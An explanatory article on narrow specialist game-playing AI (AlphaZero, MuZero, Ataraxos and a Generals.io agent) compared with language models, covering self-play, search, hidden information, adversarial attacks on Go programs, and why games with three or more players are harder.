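# Narrow specialist AI and the prospect of general strategic reasoning among many players

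## Narrow and general strategic skill: what the terms mean

Strategic skill is the ability to choose well when the result also depends on what others choose. *RTSGameBench* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI models on real-time war games, defines strategic reasoning as anticipating and influencing the actions of other agents. Researchers have mostly studied strategic skill in games, because games have fixed rules, clear results and human champions to measure against.

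Programs have overtaken those champions one game at a time. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, Libratus beat four leading poker players in 2017, and Pluribus later extended the poker result to six-player tables, as Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* recounts. Programs did not overtake the best player of Stratego, a board war game in which each side hides the ranks of its pieces, until July 2025, when Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of training Ataraxos, which can play only Stratego, at under $8,000.

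A language model has the opposite profile. It is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text, and usually train further to reason and use tools. Anyone can describe a game to one and get a move back, but the move is often poor. In *ChessArena* (2026), none of 13 language models beat Maia-1100, a chess engine that plays at human amateur level. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had newer models play each other at the war game StarCraft: Brood War and found none above beginner level. This was partly because they were slow. The game runs in real time, and the top model issued only about 13 commands a minute. Even when language models write a program to play StarCraft instead of playing it themselves, the best wins only 7% of its games against three top human-written programs (McPheeters, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, 2026).

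Some systems play one game better than any human, while others will attempt every game but play several badly. Explaining this difference requires some terms.

### States, policies and values

In chess, the *state* is everything needed to continue the game, including where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and who may still castle. An *action* is a legal move. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A cautious player's policy might be to castle early in nine games out of ten.

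A *value* is an estimate of how well a player will do from a given situation onward. If a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, then a position that a player wins half the time and draws three times in ten has a value of 0.5 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.65. It depends on how both sides play afterwards, so the same position has a lower value against a stronger opponent. The *horizon* is the number of decisions over which a player has to plan. A pawn sacrifice may pay off only twenty moves later, and a player with a horizon of five won't foresee the benefit.

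Most of the recent specialists got their policies and values from *self-play*, training in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. Moves that led to wins become more probable, and the process repeats over millions of games. Self-play needs a *simulator*, a program that gives the exact result of any action. For chess, a short program that applies the rules is enough. A simulator also makes *search* possible, in which the system looks ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing an action. A chess engine tries a capture, then each recapture, and compares the values of the resulting positions. Without a simulator, a system must rely on a *world model*, its own representation of how its surroundings respond to actions. A shopkeeper uses a world model to predict that the shop across the street will match a price cut.

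### Hidden information and other players

In chess, both players can see the whole position, but poker and Stratego have *hidden information*, meaning facts that some players know and others do not, such as the cards in a hand. A player's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the facts hidden from it. In Stratego, each side starts with 40 pieces, of which seven (six bombs and the flag) can never move. With no other clues, the probability that a given enemy piece is one of the seven is 7/40, or about 18%. Suppose that later the enemy has 20 pieces left, including all seven, and that ten of the 20 have moved. The seven must be among the ten that haven't moved, so the probability for each of those ten has risen to 70%, even though none of them has been revealed.

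With hidden information, a player also can't just choose the move with the highest value, as one can in chess. Sokota and colleagues point out that a decision's value depends partly on what the player would have done in other situations. In poker, a big bet with a strong hand earns more if the player sometimes makes the same bet with a weak one, because opponents who never face a bluff will fold. A good policy therefore often requires choosing among actions at random, with the right probabilities.

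In a *zero-sum game* the players' gains and losses always add up to zero, as when two people play poker for money. In a *general-sum game* players can gain or lose together, so cooperation can benefit them. Hanabi, a card game in which everyone shares a single score, is the extreme case. With three or more players, cooperation can also help in a zero-sum game, since two players can gain together at the expense of a third.

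A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Let sᵢ be the strategy of player i, s₋ᵢ the strategies of everyone else, and uᵢ the average payoff to player i. The set is an equilibrium if uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(t, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy t. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each sign a third of the time. Every strategy breaks even on average against an opponent who plays this way. If one player favours rock, the other gains by playing more paper, so no lopsided pair of strategies can be an equilibrium.

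### Harnesses and ratings

A language model plays a game through a *harness*, software that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple harness in a platform for contests between language models. On each chess turn, the harness sends the model the position as a line of text and the moves so far, but not a list of legal moves. The model must answer with one move. If the move is illegal, the model gets up to three more tries, and it loses the game if they all fail. Listing the legal moves would probably change the same models' scores, so a score reflects both the model and the harness.

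Those chess scores are *Elo ratings*, which measure playing strength. On the usual scale, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games, counting a draw as half a win, which is 76% for a gap of 200 and 91% for a gap of 400. Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set their weakest model at zero, so their strongest chess model's rating of 1325 does not mean that it plays like a club player rated 1325.

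### Four sources of difficulty

Games are hard for different reasons, and a program may cope with one of them and fail on another.

One reason is the number of variables. A StarCraft II player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at any given moment, according to Scharre's *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023). The number is so large because the options for each unit multiply, so that even twenty units with ten possible orders each allow 10²⁰ combinations. Hidden facts multiply in the same way. An opponent at Texas hold'em, the standard form of poker, holds one of 1,326 possible hands, while an opponent at Stratego has chosen one of more than 10³³ arrangements. Counting both sides, Stratego has roughly 10⁶⁶ starting positions and Texas hold'em has 10⁶, which matches the 10⁶⁰-fold gap that Physics Today reports. The methods that mastered poker need more computation as the amount of hidden information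 grows, and Gabriele Farina, one of the builders of Ataraxos, says in Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) that they could not scale to Stratego.

Long sequences of decisions are a separate problem. Scharre gives roughly 80 moves for a game of chess, 150 for Go and 20,000 time steps for Dota 2, a team battle game. In a longer game, it is harder to tell which decision led to the result, and small error rates add up. A player who makes a serious mistake in one of every hundred decisions, on average, has about a two-in-three chance of making 40 decisions without one, but only about a one-in-twenty chance of making 300.

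Some games also have a spatial layout, so a piece's value depends on where it stands and what is in its way. A bishop blocked by its own pawns does little, as does an army on the wrong side of a mountain range. A specialist can take the squares of its one board as direct input, while a language model that receives the board as text has to work out the lines and distances itself. Poker has no layout apart from the order of betting.

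The last source is the number of players. Each additional player is someone else to predict, and the number of possible relationships grows faster than the number of players. Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, has seven players and therefore 21 pairs who might ally. The players negotiate in private before they move, and no rule binds them to their promises.

The table places six games on these four scales. The counts for chess moves and StarCraft actions come from Scharre, and those for poker hands and Stratego arrangements from Sokota and colleagues. The other entries follow from the rules or describe a typical game.

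| Game | Many variables | Long sequences | Spatial layout | Several players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Up to 32 pieces, all visible | About 80 moves | 64 squares | 2, opposed |
| Six-player poker | 1,326 possible hands per opponent | A few decisions per hand | None | 6, each for themselves |
| Stratego | 40 hidden pieces a side, over 10³³ arrangements | Often hundreds of moves | 92 usable squares | 2, opposed |
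| StarCraft II | About 10²⁶ actions at a time, map partly hidden | Thousands of commands, in real time | Large map with terrain | Usually 2, opposed |
| Civilization | Dozens of cities and units, plus research, trade and money; map partly hidden | Hundreds of turns, many orders in each | Large map with terrain | Usually several, with trade, treaties and war |
| Diplomacy | Up to 34 units moving at once; board visible, talks secret | Perhaps 20 rounds of orders, with talks before them | 75 regions | 7, with shifting alliances |

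Specialist AIs have beaten the best humans at Stratego, which is demanding in the first three columns, and at six-player poker, which has many players but short hands and no map. Their record is weaker in Diplomacy, which combines a map with seven players who bargain. Meta's Diplomacy program, Cicero, reached the top 10% of an online league. Clubic notes that Meta claimed only human-level play.

### Four degrees of generality

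A *narrow specialist* is a system that its developers trained or wrote for one game or one planning task, and that cannot take on another until someone rebuilds or retrains it. "General" is harder to pin down, because it can mean at least four things:

1. One method works for many games, but developers retrain it for each. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go in this way.
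2. One trained system plays several known games.
3. One trained system faces a game that is new to it.
4. The system faces a situation whose rules and payoffs nobody has written down, such as a price war or the negotiation of a cease-fire.

AI can be narrow at one of these degrees and not at another. The method behind Ataraxos is not narrow at degree 1, since the same techniques produced strong programs for Hanabi and for *dou dizhu*, a three-player Chinese card game. But the trained Stratego network is narrow at degree 2, because it takes in Stratego squares and pieces and has no input for a hand of cards.

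Progress at degree 1 can also be fast without bringing degree 2 any closer. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, needed seven days on four graphics processors to produce a program that beat the best humans at an online war game, but the program plays only that game. Some specialists do not cover all of their own game. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of more than 7,000 online matches at Dota 2, but Scharre reports that its developers had to modify it, a process they called "surgery", whenever the game's publisher added characters, items or maps.

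Language models already meet degree 2, at least in breadth. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had commercial models from early 2026 play chess, two-player poker and Werewolf, an eight-player game of secret roles and persuasion, without further training. The models' rankings varied by game. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first at chess and Werewolf but eighth of ten at poker, while GPT-5.2 came first at poker and fourth at chess. A claim that a system is "general" therefore means little unless it specifies both which games the system can play and how well it plays them.

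Degree 3 is hard to test because a language model may have read a published game's rules and years of advice on how to play it, so testers can seldom be certain that a game is new to the model. Playing well at the first attempt is also different from getting better with practice. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested improvement with practice by having models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. It found little evidence that they learned from the experience.

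Self-play depends on a simulator, and at degree 4 there isn't one. Sokota and colleagues say their method is promising only for problems where someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. Claims about strategic skill get the most attention when they concern war, which is also where the word "AI" confuses the argument most. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) show that the term covers many different military systems, and that a criticism of one often does not apply to another. They ask people to name the system they mean, and for strategic skill it helps to name the degree as well.

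### The main views

There are four views on what explains the gap between specialists and language models and what would close it. The first is that strong strategic play comes only from training on one game at a time. The second is that games with three or more players pose a different and harder problem, which success at two-player games does not address. The third, more optimistic view is that general-purpose models are on their way to becoming general strategists. The fourth is that language models can become general strategists only with an outside planner or simulator to look ahead for them. Some of these views are compatible. For example, a person can believe that language models need an outside planner and also that no existing planner can handle seven players who bargain.

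## The case that strategic skill must be trained one game at a time

The simplest argument for training strategic skill one game at a time is that the programs that beat the best humans at chess, Go, poker and Stratego are all specialists. This argument is weak on its own, because the record might only reflect what researchers chose to build. The way the specialists work is a better argument, because the features that make them strong at a game also limit them to it.

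### How AlphaZero learns a game

Until 2017, the best chess programs evaluated positions using features that people had written and tuned over decades, such as king safety and the value of a pair of bishops. DeepMind's AlphaZero uses none of these features. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a program that is given only the rules, starts from random play, and combines a neural network, tree search and self-play.

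The network takes a position and returns a policy p and a value v, which ranges from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Neither output is useful before training.

The search improves on the network's first guess. During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of moves and replies until it reaches a position the search has not examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to the running average of every move along the line.

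Most lines are not worth following, so the program needs a rule for where to look next. The one that Silver and colleagues describe favours moves with a high average value, a high probability from the network and few visits so far. A common way to write it is to choose the move with the largest

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the number that have tried any move from this position, and c is a constant that sets the weight of exploration.

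Suppose that after 14 simulations the choice is between a capture and a pawn advance, with c = 1. The capture has Q = 0.5, P = 0.2 and n = 10, so it scores 0.5 + 0.2 × √14/11, or about 0.57. The pawn advance has Q = 0.4, P = 0.6 and n = 4, so it scores 0.4 + 0.6 × √14/5, or about 0.85. The next simulation goes to the pawn advance, even though the capture has done better so far, because the network gives the pawn advance a higher P and the search has tried it less often. If the pawn advance keeps averaging 0.4, it gets the next 11 simulations, and its bonus shrinks with each one until the search returns to the capture.

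In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. In training it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, which gives it more varied games to learn from. When a training game ends, the program adjusts the network to reduce this quantity for each position:

(z − v)² − π · log p + a small penalty on large network weights

The first term compares the value v with the result z. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player won, the term is 0.8² = 0.64, and if the player lost, it is 1.2² = 1.44. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities p match π, the share of visits that the search gave to each move. Training therefore pushes the network to predict immediately what the search took 800 simulations to find. A better network then improves the next search, which in turn gives the network better moves to learn from.

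The cycle is fast if there is enough hardware. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's AI processors to generate 44 million games of chess in nine hours. In 100 games against Stockfish, then the champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It beat the champion shogi program, Elmo, by 90 wins to 8. In chess, it examined only about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from searching more promising lines.

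That knowledge is specific to one game. AlphaZero used the same learning algorithm, network design and nearly all the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, but the paper states, "We trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game." According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing AI, a network that has learned shogi cannot play Go well.

### What MuZero changed

AlphaZero uses the rules both to practise and to look ahead. Its successor, MuZero, looks ahead using a learned world model instead of the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a model made of three functions. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The third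 predicts a policy and a value from any hidden state. The search then runs as in AlphaZero, except that it moves between hidden states instead of boards.

Training compares these predictions with what happened over the next five moves of real play. The hidden state only has to contain what the program needs to predict rewards, values and good moves, so it need not resemble a board and can omit details that don't affect the result.

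MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. At Go, its learned model still worked well when the program searched for ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. Across 57 Atari video games, it set a new record for the average score and beat the previous best program in 42. Search helped much less in the Atari games, where performance levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attributed this to a less accurate model.

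MuZero used the same method for 60 games, and nobody had to write the rules into the search, which looks like a step away from narrowness. But it still learns by playing the real game, and someone has to supply a program that runs it. For the Atari results it used 20 billion frames of each game, more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A more data-efficient version used 200 million frames, or about 39 days. Each game also had its own training run, and Schrittwieser and colleagues note that the method does not directly address games like poker.

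### Why hidden cards need a different method

AlphaZero and MuZero both depend on assigning one value to each position that the search reaches, but a position with hidden cards may not have a single value. Suppose a poker pot holds $100, an opponent bets another $100, and your hand beats only a bluff. Calling risks $100 to win $200. If half of the opponent's bets here are bluffs, a call earns ½ × 200 − ½ × 100 = $50 on average. If only one in five is a bluff, it loses 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = $40 on average. The cards and chips are the same in both cases, but the value of calling depends on how the opponent plays all the other hands they might hold. A sensible opponent adjusts that to how often you call, so the two policies have to be worked out together.

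*Regret matching* is a simple way to do this. After each round, a player calculates each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the one played. The player adds up each action's regrets over all rounds, ignores any negative totals, and chooses the next action with probabilities proportional to the remaining totals.

Two rounds of rock-paper-scissors show how regret matching works. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Suppose the player throws rock and meets paper, scoring −1. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Dividing each regret by their sum, 3, gives the next strategy, which plays rock with probability 0, paper with 1/3 and scissors with 2/3. If the player then throws scissors and meets rock, that round adds regrets of 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. The totals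 become 1, 3 and 2, and the strategy becomes 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

The strategy keeps shifting, but when both players of a two-player zero-sum game use regret matching, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, which here means playing each sign a third of the time. In 2007 Martin Zinkevich and colleagues extended the idea to games with many decisions by keeping separate regrets for every situation a player can tell apart, such as holding two nines after one raise. The strongest poker programs of the following decade, including Libratus, built on that method.

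Poker programs handled hidden cards by calculating values for all the hands a player might hold at once. That is practical in poker but not in Stratego, which has far too many possible arrangements of pieces, so the builders of Stratego programs had to start with a different method.

### DeepNash and Ataraxos

DeepNash, DeepMind's first attempt at Stratego, dates from 2022. It learned from about 5.5 billion games of self-play, according to The Decoder, and did not use deep search. Guinness, in *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego*, describes it bluffing and weighing the gain from a capture against the disadvantage of revealing a piece. It won 42 of its 50 counted games on Gravon, an online games site. Sokota and colleagues, who built a rival program and so aren't neutral, point out that most strong players had left Gravon by then and that DeepNash's opponents did not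 know they were facing a program. But DeepNash also played at the 2023 world championship, where it won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the top-ranked players who faced it beat it. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match against their own program, but DeepMind said DeepNash's code no longer worked.

Their own program, Ataraxos, has three networks. The setup network arranges the 40 pieces before the game, one square at a time. The move network picks a piece and a destination, and estimates the result of the game. These two learn together through self-play, because the setups supply the starting boards and the results improve both networks. The belief network trains afterwards on games between copies of the finished program, where every piece's true identity is available. It learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see.

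When information is hidden, self-play can cycle through strategies without improving, a problem that chess programs mostly avoid. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that always adapts to its latest version moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Sokota and colleagues reduce this cycling by pulling the program's policy towards random play. The pull is strong early in training, when the policy also changes in large steps, and both the pull and the steps shrink over time. Relaxing the pull too quickly gave fast early gains but left the program predictable and often easy to exploit.

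To choose a move in a real game, Ataraxos goes through these steps:

1. It draws possible arrangements of the enemy's hidden pieces from the belief network.
2. For each candidate move, it plays the game forward from those arrangements for up to 40 turns, with the move network choosing for both sides.
3. It averages the values of the positions it reaches.
4. It shifts the move network's probabilities towards the moves that did well, and draws its move from the result.

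In the match against Pim Niemeijer, the search took about 1.3 seconds and 1,000 playouts per move. In tests, adding the search to the move network raised its rating by 123 Elo points, enough to win about 67% of games against the network alone. The size of the shift in step 4 was critical. When Sokota and colleagues removed the term that keeps the new probabilities close to the move network's, the rating fell to 362 points below that of the network without search. The playouts assume an opponent who plays like Ataraxos, so the unrestrained search tuned its moves to quirks of Ataraxos that other opponents do not share.

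The training run took 163 million games. It used 16 graphics processors for a week and four more for four days to train the belief network. DeepNash needed over 30 times as many games and two to three months on 1,024 processor nodes, which Sokota and colleagues estimate cost $3 million to $4.5 million. The run needed less computing than DeepNash's partly because a purpose-built simulator makes millions of moves a second, and partly because the system learned more from each game.

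Niemeijer played his 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. He knew that it would not adapt to him, so any weakness he found in one game would still be there in the next, and he earned $100 for each win on top of his fee. He won once and drew four times. At the 2025 world championship a few weeks later, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees. These results are strong evidence that Ataraxos is superhuman against human styles of Stratego, including play designed to expose its weaknesses.

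Sokota and colleagues then used the same techniques to train separate programs for other games, even for Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces a side but shares those pieces and most of its rules with Stratego. The Barrage program won all four of its 50-game series against three players who had each been world champion twice. The Hanabi program set records for every team size from two to five, and with four players it averaged 24.85 points out of 25. The program for *dou dizhu* beat the two strongest earlier programs.

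### A faster game on a smaller budget

Generals.io is quicker than Stratego, with both sides moving twice a second. Two players build up armies on a map of up to 23 by 23 cells, and each tries to capture the other's base, called the general. A player sees only the cells next to their own territory. A public scoreboard shows how much land and how many troops each player has, so a careful player can work out whether an unseen opponent is expanding or massing for an attack.

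Straka and colleagues trained their agent for a week on four graphics processors. It had no human games to copy, and its only training signal was whether it won or lost. Over two months on the public ladder, it won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly standings. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu, who shares the highest human rating, 32 games to 18. The result against shimatetsu is the least certain, because an evenly matched agent would win at least 32 of 50 games about 3% of the time.

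The agent has no belief network, but it seems to have developed something similar. Straka and colleagues divided the map into 64 blocks and checked which block a particular part of the agent's network weighted most heavily. On turns after the armies had met but before the enemy general had come into view, that block contained the general 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% expected by chance. They caution that this does not prove the agent uses the information.

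The game also has two-against-two and free-for-all modes with the same basic rules, and the simulator runs both. Straka and colleagues trained their agent only for one-against-one play and leave the other modes to future work.

### Where the narrowness comes from

A trained network's inputs and outputs have a fixed format. AlphaZero's chess network takes in an 8-by-8 board and outputs 4,672 probabilities, one for each combination of a starting square and a way of moving. None of these is for putting a captured piece back on the board, which is a normal move in shogi. Ataraxos, which plays Stratego, takes in 487 layers of information about a 10-by-10 board. Someone who knew the game had to decide that these layers should record, for example, whether a piece has ever threatened a revealed Marshal and where each captured piece stood at the start.

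| Program | Input | Output | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess) | 8×8 board, 119 layers | 4,672 moves | 44 million games |
| AlphaZero (shogi) | 9×9 board, 362 layers | 11,259 moves | 24 million games |
| AlphaZero (Go) | 19×19 board, 17 layers | 362 moves | 21 million games |
| Ataraxos (Stratego) | 10×10 board, 487 layers | A piece and a destination | 163 million games |
| Generals.io agent | Grid up to 23×23, 38 layers, plus recent army and land totals | Nine options for each cell | Seven days of self-play |

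A new input format would not be enough, because the network's weights encode patterns of the old game. To learn the new game's patterns, the program has to practise in a simulator that is fast and exact. If the simulator gets a rule wrong, the program learns to play a different game. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 real games through their simulator, and it matched the official game on every cell of every turn. It can run more than 40 million turns a second on one processor.

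The program also needs a clear score, and a win or loss alone may not be enough for it to start learning. In Generals.io, when the two generals start at full distance, an untrained agent moving at random almost never finds the enemy general, so it has almost no wins to learn from. Straka and colleagues first placed the generals two to six cells apart, then moved them further apart as the agent improved. This fix is simple, but it is specific to that game, and a person had to devise it.

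Finally, these methods need an enormous amount of experience. A person who played ten games of chess a day for 60 years would play about 219,000 games, and AlphaZero trained on 200 times as many. People learn to play well from a tiny fraction of that number, partly because they already have ideas from elsewhere, such as the use of a decoy or the danger of overextending, which a network that starts from random weights lacks.

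Some games are hard to learn through self-play even when all these conditions hold. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) reports a study of Nim, a children's game in which players take turns removing matches from heaps. Mathematicians have known the perfect strategy for over a century, so researchers can check every move. The researchers found that learning patterns was not enough to master the game. Nim is hard for a pattern-learner because a tiny change in the heaps can reverse the result. When the player who takes the last match wins, heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are lost for the player about to move, while heaps of 3, 5 and 7 are won. In chess, by contrast, similar-looking positions usually have similar values, and AlphaZero's network relies on that.

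### The attacks on Go programs

If skill depends on practice, it might not extend to unpracticed situations, even within a single game. Go is the best test because the top programs are far stronger than people. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that Shin Jinseo, the strongest human professional, received a two-stone handicap and extra time to make his 2026 match against the open-source program KataGo roughly even.

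Four years earlier, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) had shown that a much weaker program could beat KataGo almost every time. The researchers trained an attacker by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo and letting it look up how KataGo would reply. The attacker learned to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then surround the ring, which KataGo treats as safe until it is too late to save. The attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move, a superhuman setting, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. One of the researchers learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

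*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. For one of them, KataGo's developer had already started some of the program's self-play games from positions with these rings, and the updated program never lost to the original attacker. After further training, which took 8% as much computing as the defence, the attacker won 92% of its games with only a slight variation on the old trick. Another attacker won 91% of its games by exploiting a different flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing.

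Next, Tseng and colleagues ran an arms race of nine rounds, training attacker and defender in turn. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing still won 81% of games against it. To test whether KataGo's type of network was to blame, they replaced it with a transformer, the design behind most language models, and the same attack worked. Since the attack also beats several other Go programs trained by different teams, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. A program that trains only against itself is unlikely to discover its blind spots, because its opponent shares them.

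A later network design, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), does better. It mixes transformer layers with standard ones so that the network can relate distant parts of the board. This cut an attack program's success rate from 70% to 24%, which is still a lot of losses to a trick that novices can learn to avoid. The design may also prove weaker against a newly trained attacker, as the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested did.

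The weakness also appears outside Go. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-play agents on small poker games and several other games, with an adversary that could remove some of their legal actions. Well-chosen removals hurt the agents more than random ones, by a factor that rose from 2.2 in a poker game with 50 states to 4.8 in one with 5,531. More training did not help the agents recover.

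These results are the strongest evidence for the view that skill must be trained one game at a time, because they show that a program can be skilled at a game without understanding it. If KataGo had a general grasp of when stones are in danger, it would also recognise when a ring of stones is in danger. Instead, its judgement seems to be accurate on the kinds of position that self-play produces and unreliable on others. Since its ability does not extend from ordinary groups of stones to rings, it is unlikely to extend to a different game such as Stratego.

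The attacks are limited evidence, though. The attackers needed a great deal of computing power and could query their target as often as they liked. No human player has faced an opponent trained against a frozen copy of their brain, so people might have similar blind spots. But a person who has seen the trick once or twice can avoid its variations, while KataGo kept losing to them after training on many examples.

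### The reply that the method is general

Many researchers would accept all of this and still object to calling the field narrow, because the training methods transfer between games even though the trained systems don't. AlphaZero's settings carried over from Go to chess and shogi almost unchanged, and the techniques behind Ataraxos worked in games with opponents, with teammates and with a mixture of the two.

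Training methods are also getting simpler. For years, researchers assumed that games with hidden information needed specialised algorithms descended from regret matching. *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (Nadis, 2026) reports on work at MIT that found that policy-gradient methods, an overlooked class of generic algorithms, did much better than expected in such games. These methods make an action more probable when it turns out better than the program had predicted. Both Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent use them. Straka and colleagues also reached superhuman play without many of the components that earlier projects had relied on, such as a pool of past opponents to train against.

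Falling costs strengthen the reply. Training a separate specialist for every problem is unaffordable at several million dollars a game, but at $8,000 and about a week of computing, it may be a reasonable way to get strategic skill wherever someone needs it. A general strategist could then be a system that trains a new specialist on demand, and it would hardly matter that each specialist plays only one game.

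But a training bill doesn't include the experts' work. The Ataraxos team built a fast simulator that handled Stratego's complicated rules against chasing, gave the setup phase its own network, and chose the 487 layers of input. The Generals.io team designed their agent's first lessons. This work takes experts much longer than a week, and it is possible only if the rules are known. So the reply is convincing for games and problems that someone can simulate as exactly as a game.

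The reply also exposes a gap in the original argument, because the specialists show that training on one game is enough for superhuman play, but not that it is necessary. Silver and colleagues never trained one network on chess, shogi and Go together, so the failure of a shogi network at Go is little evidence of what joint training would have produced. A fixed 8-by-8 input is a design choice that engineers made because it worked. The failures against ring-shaped groups are harder to explain away, because the format was right, the rules were the same, and the program had played millions of games.

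## The case that three or more players make a different and harder problem

Nearly all the programs in the previous section play against a single opponent. A two-player zero-sum game has a strategy that cannot lose on average, which gives self-play a definite target. According to the second view, self-play no longer has this target once a third player joins.

### What an equilibrium guarantees two players

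Brown and Sandholm point out in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) that earlier superhuman programs for chess, Go and two-player poker all aimed at an approximate Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy will at least break even on average against any opponent, if neither seat has an advantage or the players alternate seats.

Suppose Ann and Ben are playing each other for money, both using their equilibrium strategies. By definition, Ben can't raise his average winnings by switching strategies. Since every dollar Ann loses goes to Ben, he can't hurt her by switching either. If one seat is worth $2 a round, Ann wins at least $2 on average in that seat and loses at most $2 on average in the other, so she at least breaks even over both.

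Ann doesn't need to know anything about Ben for this to work, and they don't need to have the same equilibrium in mind. If a two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria, any of Ann's equilibrium strategies combined with any of Ben's is also an equilibrium. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, note that this is why a program can work out its strategy before it meets anyone.

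### What changes with a third player

With three players, Ben can hurt Ann by changing his strategy without helping himself, because Cal may gain what Ann loses. An equilibrium only rules out changes that benefit the player who makes them.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each put $10 into a pot and the winner takes all $30. Near the end, Cal can no longer win, but his last move decides whether Ann or Ben does. Cal is down $10 either way, so both choices are consistent with an equilibrium. Ann ends up either $20 ahead or $10 behind, and her skill can't affect which. This can't happen with two players, because if Ben's result is the same after either of two moves, so is Ann's.

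Players can also team up. In another simple game, three players each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them $1. If all three toss fair coins, everyone breaks even on average and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if Ann and Ben secretly toss one coin between them and both show the result, Cal pays $2 half the time and nothing otherwise, so he loses an average of $1 a round whatever he does.

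Having three or more players can cause problems even when nobody is scheming. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players simultaneously pick points on a ring and each wants to be far from the others. Suppose the ring is a clock face and each of three sellers scores the distance in hours to the nearest rival. If they stand at 12, 4 and 8, everyone scores 4, and any seller who moves alone scores less. This is an equilibrium, and so are 1-5-9, 2-6-10 and 3-7-11, with the sellers in any order.

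Suppose Ann works out 12-4-8 and goes to 12, Ben works out 1-5-9 and goes to 5, and Cal works out 3-7-11 and goes to 7. Each has found an exact equilibrium and played their part in it, but 12-5-7 is not an equilibrium. Ben is two hours from Cal and would have scored 3 instead of 2 by standing at 4. If all three choose among the evenly spaced equilibria at random, they end up evenly spaced only once in 72 games. More computing power wouldn't help, because each has already solved the game and needs to know which solution the others expect.

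### How hard equilibria are to compute

Another argument is computational. Known methods can find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the game's size. Nobody has found such a method for general-sum games, even with two players.

Finding a Nash equilibrium in these games is *PPAD-complete*. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be very hard to find. The search is like following a trail through a building with more rooms than anyone could visit, where each room has at most one entrance and one exit. A person who starts in a room with only an exit knows that the trail ends somewhere, but may have to walk all of it to learn where. "Complete" means that a fast method for finding equilibria would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and most computer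 scientists think that is impossible.

Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard to solve as two-player general-sum games. Brown and Sandholm explain that any two-player general-sum game can be made zero-sum by adding a third player who makes no decisions, pays whatever the other two jointly win and collects whatever they jointly lose. The payoffs then add up to zero, but finding an equilibrium is no easier.

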